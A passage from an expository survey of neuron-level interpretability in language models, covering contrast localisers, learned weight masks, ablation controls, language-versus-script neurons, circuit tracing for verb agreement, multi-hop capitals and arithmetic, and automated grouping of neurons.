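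Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used the method to compare grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. For each unit, they took the absolute value of its activation at the last token of every sentence and computed Welch's t-statistic,

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

where *m* is the average, *s*² the variance and *n* the number of sentences in each condition. If the averages are 2.0 and 1.5, both variances are 1 and there are 100 sentences of each kind, *t* is 0.5/0.141, or about 3.5. The units with the highest *t* form the group. As the title reports, different types of agreement shared units. The main results use the top 1%, but they also held with 0.5% and 5%.

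A unit can have a high *t* without the model needing it for the task. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) object that the language network could be an effect of outlier neurons. A few units have extreme values, and zeroing them can damage a model's performance on any task. If the localiser selects such units, zeroing them will lower language performance even if they have no special role in language.

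Localisers have done worse on other abilities. AlKhamissi and Tuckute (2025) report on the language network's project page that removing the units for mathematics affected performance on mathematical tests in some models but not in others. The same was true of units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) then tested both localisers on 16 models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs for theory of mind, and hard sums with easy ones for mathematics.

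Zeroing the top 1% of units did not lower accuracy significantly more than zeroing random units on any test. On one mathematical test, zeroing the least active units did the most damage. On all three theory-of-mind tests, the mathematics units mattered more than the theory-of-mind units. Twenty stories may be too few to isolate an ability, and Jamaa and colleagues also suspect that the outputs of whole layers are too coarse. The axes of those outputs are not a privileged basis, so there may be no compact set of axes for a contrast to identify.

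*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) gives a more favourable result. In 20 models, its theory-of-mind units appeared to contribute to pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. However, the control zeroed the least active units, which changes little because their activations are already near zero. Random units would have been a fairer comparison.

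### Learned masks over weights

A third way to find a specialised part is to search for one directly by training. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) take a trained network, freeze its weights and attach an on-off switch to each one. A second round of training adjusts only the switches, using examples of one function, such as addition in a network that can both add and multiply. It minimises

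loss on the chosen function + penalty × number of weights left on

in a form smooth enough for gradients to work. Suppose the penalty is 0.1. If switching off one weight raises the loss on addition by 0.5 and switching off another raises it by 0.02, the first weight stays and the second goes. The surviving weights form a subnetwork that is sufficient for addition on the examples used. Repeating the search for multiplication gives a second subnetwork, and the overlap shows how much the two functions share.

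This search can keep weights that matter only in combination, which a ranking of single neurons cannot do. Csordás and colleagues found that common networks often fail to reuse a subnetwork when the same function is needed in two places. For example, a network may learn addition separately for each of two pairs of inputs.

Choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training, so the switches might produce a solution that the full network does not use. To check, a researcher can run the same search on an untrained network. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is little evidence of what that network had learned. Another check is whether the selected weights are also necessary in the full network.

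### Tests for a specialised group

Whichever method selects a group, it should pass four tests before anyone treats it as a part of the network with its own function:

- Removing it does more harm than removing equally many random neurons from the same layers.
- The harm falls mainly on the function that the group is named after.
- Another group shows the opposite pattern, which psychologists call a *double dissociation*.
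- The result survives reasonable changes to the thresholds.

Random neurons used as a control have to come from the same layers as the language neurons, because some layers are more fragile than others. In LLaMA-2 70B, about 30% of the language neurons are in the second of 80 layers, while a random set spread evenly over the network would have little more than 1% of its neurons there. If disabling the language neurons did more damage than disabling that random set, the reason might just be that the second layer is fragile.

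*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports a stricter control, using random neurons that matched the selected ones in number at every layer and were shifted by the same number of standard deviations. Shifting the random neurons raised the loss by 0.013 nats on average, both on the target language and on the others. Shifting the selected neurons raised it by 1.198 nats on the target language and 0.006 on the others. This is strong evidence that some neurons matter much more for one language than for the rest.

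The evidence for LAPE's own neurons conflicts. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, compared them in LLaMA2-7B with random neurons and with neurons that they chose by estimated contribution to the output. The table shows the accuracy on multiple-choice tests after they zeroed each set of "Vietnamese" neurons:

| Neurons zeroed | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
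| LAPE | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| random | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| CRANE | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |

Zeroing the neurons selected by LAPE reduced Vietnamese accuracy less than zeroing random ones. Zeroing CRANE's neurons did far more harm, bringing Vietnamese accuracy down to the level of guessing, which is 25% on these four-option questions. It also removed about half of the model's lead over guessing in English. Le and Li describe such neurons as "language-selective but non-exclusive".

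The type of test may explain why LAPE's neurons mattered in Tang and colleagues' experiments but not in Le and Li's. Multiple-choice questions require the model to understand a language but hardly to write it. Mondal and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they zeroed LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1, accuracy on XNLI, where the model labels the relation between two sentences, fell by at most 1.5 points. On XQuAD, where the answer is a piece of text in the language, exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 33% in Chinese and from 38% to 23% in Hindi. Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing does little harm to task performance, but their XNLI results support this better than their XQuAD results.

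Results for a single group can mislead even with a good control. Suppose zeroing a group lowers accuracy by 20 points on logic puzzles and by 2 on grammar. The group may matter more for logic, or logic puzzles may be more sensitive to any disturbance. If zeroing another group lowers accuracy by 20 points on grammar and by 2 on logic puzzles, a general difference in sensitivity between the tasks cannot explain both results.

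In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran the largest version of this test so far, with 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and used attribution scores to select the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to each task. They then set those neurons to their values from the other problem in the pair and measured accuracy on all the other tasks.

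| Neurons changed | Average fall on other tasks in the same domain | Average fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Each domain depended mainly on its own neurons, and this pattern held at other thresholds and with both zero and mean ablation. Differences between layers are unlikely to explain the pattern, because the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning are concentrated in the same middle and late layers. Han and colleagues chose the four domains because they engage different networks in the human brain, and they see the result as a sign that intelligent systems in general tend to become modular.

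The averages within a domain may overstate the grouping because some tasks are near-duplicates, such as several arithmetic tasks that differ only in whether the numbers are digits or words. Tasks in a domain also share vocabulary. Han and colleagues address this with GPT-2, which represents word meanings but cannot do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This is some evidence that shared vocabulary alone does not explain the grouping, although attribution also has little to trace when a model fails a task.

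Mondal and colleagues compared LAPE with a rule that selects neurons whose activations often exceed a high percentile, and found that the two methods selected largely different neurons. Some disagreement is expected because the second rule does not compare languages. Still, two studies of the "Hindi neurons" in one model may describe different neurons if they use different selection methods.

### Language or script

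Hindi and English differ in script as well as in grammar and vocabulary. To separate the effect of script, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, rewrote sentences in Latin letters, so that पानी ("water") became "pānī". They used LAPE to select neurons for each version and measured the overlap (IoU) between the two sets. A neuron that responds to Hindi regardless of script should appear in both.

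In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap after rewriting was mostly below 0.3 for languages that do not normally use Latin letters. The neurons for the rewritten text also had close to zero overlap with the English neurons. Shuffling the words of each sentence, which destroys the grammar but keeps the script, had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap between original and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. Since LAPE can find much the same neurons twice, the low overlap after rewriting is not just noise.

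Rewriting changes the tokens as well as the letters, so the first layers would have to respond differently in any case. But the overlap stayed low in later layers, peaking at about 0.3 around layer 9. The model's unfamiliarity with the rewritten text doesn't seem to be the whole reason either, because Verma and colleagues found the same split in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate such text reasonably well.

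Earlier results may also partly reflect writing systems. After Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered one question in a mixture of Traditional characters and English. About a quarter of their Chinese and Japanese neurons were shared, and the two writing systems have many characters in common. The distribution method found that 93% of the neurons it linked to Chinese also served another language, most often Japanese. If these neurons represented languages independently of their writing, there would be little reason for Chinese to share more neurons with Japanese than with Vietnamese.

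Language neurons carry information about more than script. Verma and colleagues zeroed the neurons that LAPE selected for both the original text and text with its words shuffled, and the model's perplexity on Hindi rose to 2.79 times its normal value. Zeroing random neurons raised it to 1.06 times, and zeroing neurons that LAPE selected only for the original text raised it to 1.08 times. The neurons that matter most for writing Hindi therefore seem to depend more on its words and letters than on word order.

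### Why languages separate more easily than subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, asked whether models have separate neurons for academic subjects. They measured each neuron's average absolute activation on four domains, and divided each average by the sum of all four to get the neuron's share for that domain. They counted a neuron as strongly selective if it had a share above 0.6. A neuron with averages of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 has a share of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 for the first domain, which is exactly at the threshold, so it doesn't count.

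Between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons in each of three models passed when the domains were English, code, Spanish and Chinese. None of the 939,008 neurons passed when the domains were quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. Yet a linear probe could identify the subject of a question from the activations with over 85% accuracy, so the models do represent the subject, but not in neurons specific to it.

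Ablation showed a similar contrast. Zeroing the 2% of neurons most selective for a language or for code raised the loss on that domain by 1.8 to 3.4 nats more than zeroing random neurons did, and barely affected the other domains. Zeroing the neurons selective for a subject hurt performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others. The random neurons matched the selected ones in total number but not in each layer. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, so part of their effect could come from those layers being sensitive to ablation.

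Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Chinese and English text consist of different tokens, so training on one mostly doesn't change the neurons for the other. Biology and physics texts share most of their words, so they update the same neurons. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers studied three models that were already trained and did not vary the data. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on a corpus where each subject has its own artificial vocabulary.

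Han and colleagues' results count against the stronger claim that separate groups form only where the tokens differ. Their reasoning tasks were mostly in English, yet social and physical reasoning depended on different neurons. The two studies may disagree because they selected neurons differently. Armstrong and colleagues averaged a neuron's activity over whole questions, and most of the words in those questions could appear in any subject. Han and colleagues compared two nearly identical problems, which cancels most of what the problems share and leaves the neurons that affect the answer. Biology might also be a poor category to search for, since one biology question may need arithmetic and another only a remembered fact.

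A group of neurons can be separable from others and still be mislabeled. Armstrong and colleagues tested the three models on school-level mathematics problems written in English. In each model, zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did, and it had a larger effect than zeroing the English neurons. The exact sizes are uncertain because the test used only 150 problems. The label "code" describes the texts used to find these neurons better than it describes what the neurons do.

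### Amplifying language neurons

Raising the activity of neurons selected for a language is an effective way to make a model use that language more. LLaMA-2 70B often answered questions in the wrong language, so Tang and colleagues raised the activity of the desired language's neurons to its average level for that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese, but ratings of the answers' quality changed little.

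Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, extended the test to more languages and to models from three families. They gave a model an incomplete sentence in one language and compared the probabilities of the correct answer in that language and in a target language. Their score is the share of sentences for which amplification made the target-language answer more likely relative to the other. The score averaged over 90% with the best settings, but it counts even tiny shifts, so it does not measure how often the model would have switched languages. Between Indonesian and Malay, which are very similar, the score was often only about 50%.

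Their results also raise a problem for the many studies that switch neurons off by setting them to zero. With Indonesian sentences, zeroing the *English* neurons moved the balance towards English in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with only 5% to 34% when the neurons were set to a low value from their usual range. An inactive gate usually has a slightly negative value, so zeroing it raises it. Mondal and colleagues also argue that zero is not a true "off" state.

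Amplifying a language's neurons does not reliably make a model better at using that language. When Rahmanisa and colleagues amplified the neurons of the language they were testing, average accuracy on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, though some languages gained up to 10 points. Amplifying the neurons of a different language lowered accuracy on one of the reasoning tests by 3.4 to 7.2 points on average.

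Mondal and colleagues tested whether language neurons could help a model apply what it had learned in English to languages with less training data. They trained Llama 3.1 on XNLI in English, then tested it in other languages with each language's neurons set to their average activation for that language. This raised accuracy from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu and from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi, but lowered it from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. On XQuAD, the same change cut the share of exactly correct answers in Chinese from 56% to 10%. Training only the language neurons did not help either, and training random neurons gave similar results.

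Mondal and colleagues suspect that the neurons are polysemantic and that overwriting them therefore also destroys information the task needs. The neurons' effect on the output language also suggests that a model that does poorly in Urdu may already identify Urdu as the language to use but lack vocabulary or facts, which a stronger language signal cannot supply.

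## Tracing the neurons behind one behaviour

A *circuit* is a set of units and the connections through which one unit raises or lowers another's activation. It shows how the units work together, which a list of the neurons that matter for Hindi or arithmetic does not. Researchers usually trace a circuit for one narrow behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. In the language models below, a neuron is a hidden value of an MLP block, while in the vision networks it is usually a whole channel.

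### Circuits in vision networks

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published a series of articles, including *Zoom In* and work on curve detectors, that explained neurons in image networks by the weights connecting them. Suppose a neuron responds to a certain curve, and has large positive weights from neurons that detect short edges along the curve and negative weights from neurons that detect edges crossing it. These weights show how the network builds a curve from edges. They also support the label "curve" without relying on the images that activate the neuron most. This method is slow, and Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) note in *NeurFlow* that researchers had to build such circuits by hand.

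NeurFlow builds a circuit automatically for one class of image. It starts from the output unit for that class and works backwards, repeating these steps for each neuron it reaches:

1. Collect the image patches that activate the neuron most.
2. In the previous layer, find the "core concept neurons", the small set whose removal would change that collection the most.
3. Sort the patches into clusters of similar ones, because a polysemantic neuron responds to several kinds.
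4. Group the core neurons that respond to similar clusters, and score the links between groups.

The second step would require trying too many sets of neurons, so the program ranks the neurons by integrated gradients and keeps a fixed number. Cao and colleagues report that this score correlates strongly with the change that results from removing a neuron. The program scores links separately for each cluster of patches, so two neurons could have a strong link for wheels and a weak one for windows. The procedure defines a neuron by the patches that activate it most strongly, so it can miss what the neuron does at weaker activations.

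### Scoring neurons for verb agreement

For language models, the most detailed comparison of circuit methods at the level of neurons is Arora and colleagues' study of verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Their test has four kinds of unfinished sentence:

| Sentence | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
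| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |

Each sentence has a partner in which the relevant noun is plural instead of singular, or the reverse. For each kind of sentence, the researchers used 300 pairs to choose neurons and another 40 to test the choice. They counted the same neuron at two different tokens as two units.

They compared two attribution scores. Let *v* be a neuron's activation on the original sentence, *v*′ its activation on the partner, and *m* the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons, starts here from the partner's activation instead of zero:

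score = (*v* − *v*′) × the average of ∂*m*/∂*v* as the activation moves from *v*′ to *v*

Arora and colleagues approximated the average with ten steps, each of which needs its own backward pass through the model. The other score, RelP (relevance patching), needs only one:

score = (*v* − *v*′) × ∂*m*/∂*v* in a linearised copy of the model

The copy gives the same output as the model on the sentence in question, but it treats some quantities as constants when computing gradients. These are the attention pattern, the divisor in each normalisation step and the factor by which SiLU multiplies its input.

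One nonlinearity remains, because a gated neuron multiplies two products that both depend on the input. Take a neuron with a gate product of 2 and an up product of −1.5. SiLU multiplies the gate product by 0.88, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × (−1.5) = −2.64. Multiplying each product by its own gradient gives −2.64 for the gate and −2.64 for the up product, which add up to twice the actual activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this multiplication. With that correction, the scores of a layer's inputs add up to the layer's output, so the backward pass counts nothing twice.

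RelP treats the normalisation divisor and attention patterns as constants, so its scores leave out any effect a neuron has by changing them. Entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, and other neurons work by changing which tokens an attention head attends to. A circuit traced with RelP may therefore omit neurons that matter.

To build a circuit, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by score and took the top *k*, for many values of *k*. They then returned to the original model and set everything outside the circuit to its average value. If *m*(all) is the average logit difference in the intact model, *m*(none) the difference with every candidate unit ablated, *m*(circuit) the difference with only the circuit kept and *m*(rest) the difference with only the circuit ablated, then

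faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(all) − *m*(none)]

completeness = [*m*(rest) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(all) − *m*(none)]

Suppose the intact model has a difference of 4.2 and the fully ablated one 0.2. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.6/4.0 = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 0.6, the circuit's completeness is 0.4/4.0 = 0.1, where 0 is ideal. Ranking neurons separately can miss neurons that back each other up, and measuring completeness helps detect this. If such backups remained outside the circuit, the model would still produce the right verb after the circuit was removed, and completeness would be well above 0.

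Switching from MLP outputs to MLP activations shrank the circuits about a hundredfold, but with integrated gradients they were still somewhat larger than circuits of features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). With RelP, neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. If anything, the comparison favoured the SAEs, because they reproduce a layer's activity imperfectly and Arora and colleagues let the unexplained remainder join a circuit as an extra unit. The large difference in circuit size between activations and outputs also appeared in two Gemma-2 models.

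RelP's advantage may be limited to fine-grained units. On a benchmark for tracing circuits among attention heads and whole MLP blocks, its average error for Llama 3.1 was 0.08, the same as a plain gradient method's.

Arora and colleagues also examined a 500-unit circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject noun and the preposition after it, they mostly found middle-layer neurons that track whether the noun is plural. At the last word, they found neurons in the final layers that track the form of the upcoming verb. One neuron in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages, but a reader relying on its automatic description, which begins "words indicating qualities or categories", would have missed this role.

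### From Dallas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had used learned features to trace these steps in one of their models. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

This time they had no partner sentence, so they set *v*′ to zero and scored each neuron by its whole activation times the gradient. They replaced *m* with the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of this sum, which left 257. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six clusters: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three).

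The names describe the clusters' apparent roles in this one question better than they describe the individual neurons. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. The description of one of the "say Austin" neurons is about words ending in "un". The six clusters match the categories that Anthropic's researchers had found, but the people who chose and sorted the neurons already knew those categories, which makes the match weaker evidence.

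Interventions give better evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in one cluster at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer for every cluster except "state", and the changes fit the clusters' names. When they suppressed the "Texas" cluster, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. However, they chose the factor separately for each cluster, and a factor such as −4 reverses the sign of a neuron's activation and takes it far outside its usual range. The test is therefore clearer evidence that the clusters can affect the answer than of how much they affect it in a normal run.

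The researchers then tested one neuron on all 50 questions in their dataset. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 (L23/N8079) belongs to the "say a capital" cluster and acts through negative activations. Changing only this neuron's activation, to between zero and twice its normal value, made the state the top answer instead of the capital in most of the questions. The effect is much stronger than the one Huang and colleagues found when they swapped the values of single neurons in GPT-2 XL. It also supports the two-step account, since the model would be unlikely to answer "Texas" unless it had already worked out the state. The neuron appears to control what kind of answer the model gives rather than store the fifty capitals.

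### Neurons that do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a useful test because the right answer is known for every input, so researchers can plot a neuron's activation for each pair of numbers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this for four language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Using prompts such as "226 − 68 =", they first located the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered by patching in values from other prompts. In Llama3-8B, these components alone had an average faithfulness of 0.96. The answer became readable at the last token from layer 16 onwards, and about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each layer after that were enough to compute it. The important neurons differ between operations. For example, roughly 45% of those for addition were not important for subtraction, multiplication or division.

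Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range. Others respond to a single operand, for instance when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues defined a set of such rules after looking at examples, then used a program that matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one rule. A neuron matched a rule if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with those that fit the rule, so some matches are loose.

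Ablation supports the matches between neurons and rules. Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and did less damage to other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems because each problem fits several rules, and the remaining neurons still promote the answer. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising every problem or following a general algorithm. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

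Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found more organisation than this in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it for sums and for the month, weekday or hour a given number of steps after another. The model first adds ordinary numbers, so six months after August becomes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The researchers had expected it to count around a circle of 12 months or seven days.

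To find where this happens, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which is trained to find directions in the residual stream that carry one quantity. If a set of directions carries the month, copying the activity along them from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. The tests pointed to the MLP block in layer 18, which takes in the two inputs and outputs the result. When the researchers copied the result of a months question into an addition prompt, the model usually printed the sum, such as 14, or sometimes the sum plus 100. This revealed the correct sum 63% of the time even for months questions that the model had answered wrongly, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the number into a month.

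Feucht and colleagues next scored each neuron in the layer by how much of its output vector lies along the directions for the result:

write score = length of the part of *w* along those directions / length of *w*

In this layer, 28 neurons met a cut-off of 0.4 for addition, chosen by eye. The sets for weekdays, months and hours contain 15, 16 and 26 neurons, and almost all of these are among the 28.

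The activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls regularly as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons that share a period jointly encode the remainder when the sum is divided by that period. For the sum 14, the remainders are 0 for a period of 2, 4 for periods of 5 and 10, and 14 for a period of 20. The short periods help distinguish the correct answer from nearby ones. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and zeroing those two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

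The table shows the model's accuracy after Feucht and colleagues changed neurons in layer 18 and left the other layers alone:

| Task | Intact | Only the 28 kept | The 28 zeroed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| sums of two numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

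The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to the answers, but the rest of the model can still answer many questions without them. When only the 28 remained, most of the new errors were in sums of large numbers, perhaps because the cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods.

A second method finds many of the same neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), which mainly looks for groups of neurons without naming a task, ranked neurons by a gradient score that takes little compute. The ranking recovered 17 of the 28 neurons for addition, 20 of the 26 for hours, 13 of the 16 for months and 14 of the 15 for weekdays.

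The two accounts of arithmetic conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active for even sums could be a heuristic in one and a period-2 neuron in the other. They differ on whether the rules form an unordered collection or a system. A system explains why the same neurons handle both numbers and months, which separate collections of rules for each task would not explain. But Feucht and colleagues explain only addition in one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues cover four operations across half the network, so looser rules could well account for much of what happens in the other layers and operations.

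### How a researcher's choices shape a circuit

All these studies use prompts built from templates. Templates make it easy to change one thing at a time, but a circuit may depend on the wording. The held-out sentences in the verb test follow the same four patterns as the sentences used to choose the neurons. Feucht and colleagues tried other wordings. When the prompt asked about the time of a flight, the intact model was right 39.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 20.3% when they kept only the 28 neurons in layer 18, slightly worse than the 23.0% when they zeroed those neurons. The 28 neurons are therefore not sufficient for that wording, even within their own layer.

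A neuron's score also depends on the baseline. A neuron with an activation of 5 on both sentences of a pair scores zero, because *v* − *v*′ is zero. With a baseline of zero, the same neuron scores 5 times the gradient, which may be large even though the neuron does nothing specific to the task. This probably explains why, in the Dallas study, Arora and colleagues manually excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many tokens. They had good reason to treat these neurons as uninformative, but the model may still need them. On the verb test, MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits when the researchers ablated units to zero instead of to their averages. That result concerns the ranking of methods, and the individual neurons in a circuit could still change with the baseline.

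Circuit size is the hardest problem. Tracing one short question gave 257 neurons, and the six-cluster diagram covers fewer than a tenth of them. There are far more connections than neurons. When Arora and colleagues traced links among the top 1,000 neurons for verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 links to reach a faithfulness of 0.8. Circuits of learned features are also large. Birardi and Paulo report in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that these circuits contain thousands of units even for short prompts.

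### Automating the reading

Sorting the units of a traced circuit into groups and naming them by hand can take one to two hours for a single prompt. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this work. It avoids the usual neuron descriptions, which are based on the texts that activate a neuron most, because they focus on the words around where the neuron is active. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

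ADAG instead gives each neuron two profiles for every prompt. One records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each of the top candidate answers. The program compares two neurons by computing the similarity of their input profiles, *a*, and of their output profiles, *b*, setting negative values to zero. It then takes the harmonic mean,

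similarity = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

and averages it over the prompts in which both neurons appear. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, the result is 0.32, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary average. If the neurons have opposite effects on the answers, the result is zero however similar their inputs are. This keeps neurons that promote "Austin" apart from those that suppress it.

A clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons into groups, and the researchers choose how many. Language models write separate descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs, and score each description by how well it predicts the profiles. For eight groups that people had made in the Dallas circuit, the program's input descriptions scored 0.77 on average and an expert's scored 0.78. The program's output descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65, although the program kept the best of 20 attempts at each description.

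On the capitals questions, Arora and colleagues asked for 64 clusters. Before any change, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing most of the clusters hardly affected this, but a few had large effects:

| Cluster zeroed | Result for the Dallas question |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin 98.4% |
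| "Hawaii Hilo" | Austin 96.5% |

Zeroing the first cluster had a similar effect on two other questions. It made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". Where the right answer was "Atlanta", the wrong answer "Georgia" already had a probability of roughly 63%, and zeroing the cluster raised it to 96.5%. ADAG therefore recovered the main steps of the earlier hand-made circuit. It also produced many weak clusters named after other states, and the boundaries between clusters are not sharp. At 64 clusters, the silhouette score was 0.19, on a scale where 1 means tight, well-separated clusters and values near 0 mean overlapping ones.

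Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method, in which a language model groups the units in a circuit based on short descriptions of them. With learned features in Gemma-2-2B, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. It placed only 21.6% of neurons in groups, compared with 60.2% of learned features, and found no neuron group for Vermont in a question about Burlington. Many neurons may not represent a clear concept, but the descriptions may also miss concepts that neurons do represent, because they are based mainly on the texts that activate each neuron most strongly.

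Their test on about 200 addition problems raises a doubt about all such scores. The groups scored well on the standard measures. Given a group's description, a language model picked the unit that belonged to the group from ten candidates 87% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. But only 12 of the 1,885 group names referred to any step of arithmetic. Most named digits and symbols in the prompt, such as "plus sign", which are visible without tracing a circuit.

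## Finding recurring neuron groups without naming a task

The searches for specialised groups and circuits described so far mostly began with something people had chosen, such as a language, a school subject or a sentence template, so they can give a group of neurons a misleading name. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, found an example in Mistral 7B. For each of several kinds of text, they removed enough of the most selective neurons to lower next-token accuracy on that text by about a fifth. The "philosophy papers" neurons turned out not to be specific to philosophy, since removing them cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of its normal value, while removing the "European Parliament" neurons left it at 78%.

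Researchers can also group neurons by how they behave over a large, mixed collection of inputs and name the groups afterwards. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, argue that nobody knows in advance which functions a model keeps separate, so nobody can pick the right texts to reveal them. In this section, "neuron" means a hidden value of an MLP block, except in one study that uses the axes of the block's output.

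### Neurons that are active together

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) wanted to reduce the computation needed to run language models. They worked mainly with T5, an older model with ReLU neurons. In a version with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. If neurons that activate together were grouped, the model could compute a few groups and skip the rest. Models designed this way from the start are called mixtures of experts, and each group is an "expert".

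Zhang and colleagues drew a graph for each layer, with a link between every two neurons *n* and *m*. The weight of the link is

co-activation(*n*, *m*) = Σ *h*ₙ(*x*) × *h*ₘ(*x*)

where the sum covers the inputs *x* on which both activations are positive. If one neuron has activations of 2, 0 and 1 on three inputs and another has 3, 4 and 2, the weight is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. An algorithm then cut the layer into groups of 32 neurons with strong links inside each group, and a small extra network predicted which groups an input would need. With only 20% of the neurons in use, T5 scored 79.0% on a reading-comprehension test, compared with 81.3% for the full model.

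This result is weaker evidence for natural groups than it appears, because random groups of the same size scored 75.0%. When the program chose groups using the actual activations instead of predicting them, random groups reached 80.0% and co-activation groups 80.8%. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the small number of active neurons, regardless of how they are grouped.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for functions in groups of this kind. They scored T5's neurons on 576 small tests, such as telling two senses of a word apart, recognising true facts or classifying sentences, and called a group functional if it contained more top-scoring neurons than expected by chance. For the classification tasks, 12.0% of the groups were functional, compared with 0.7% of random groups. For word senses, the gap was much smaller, at 33.8%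 to 25.2%. The groups' ranking on the tests had largely settled after about 15% of training, while the ranking of single neurons took about 75%.

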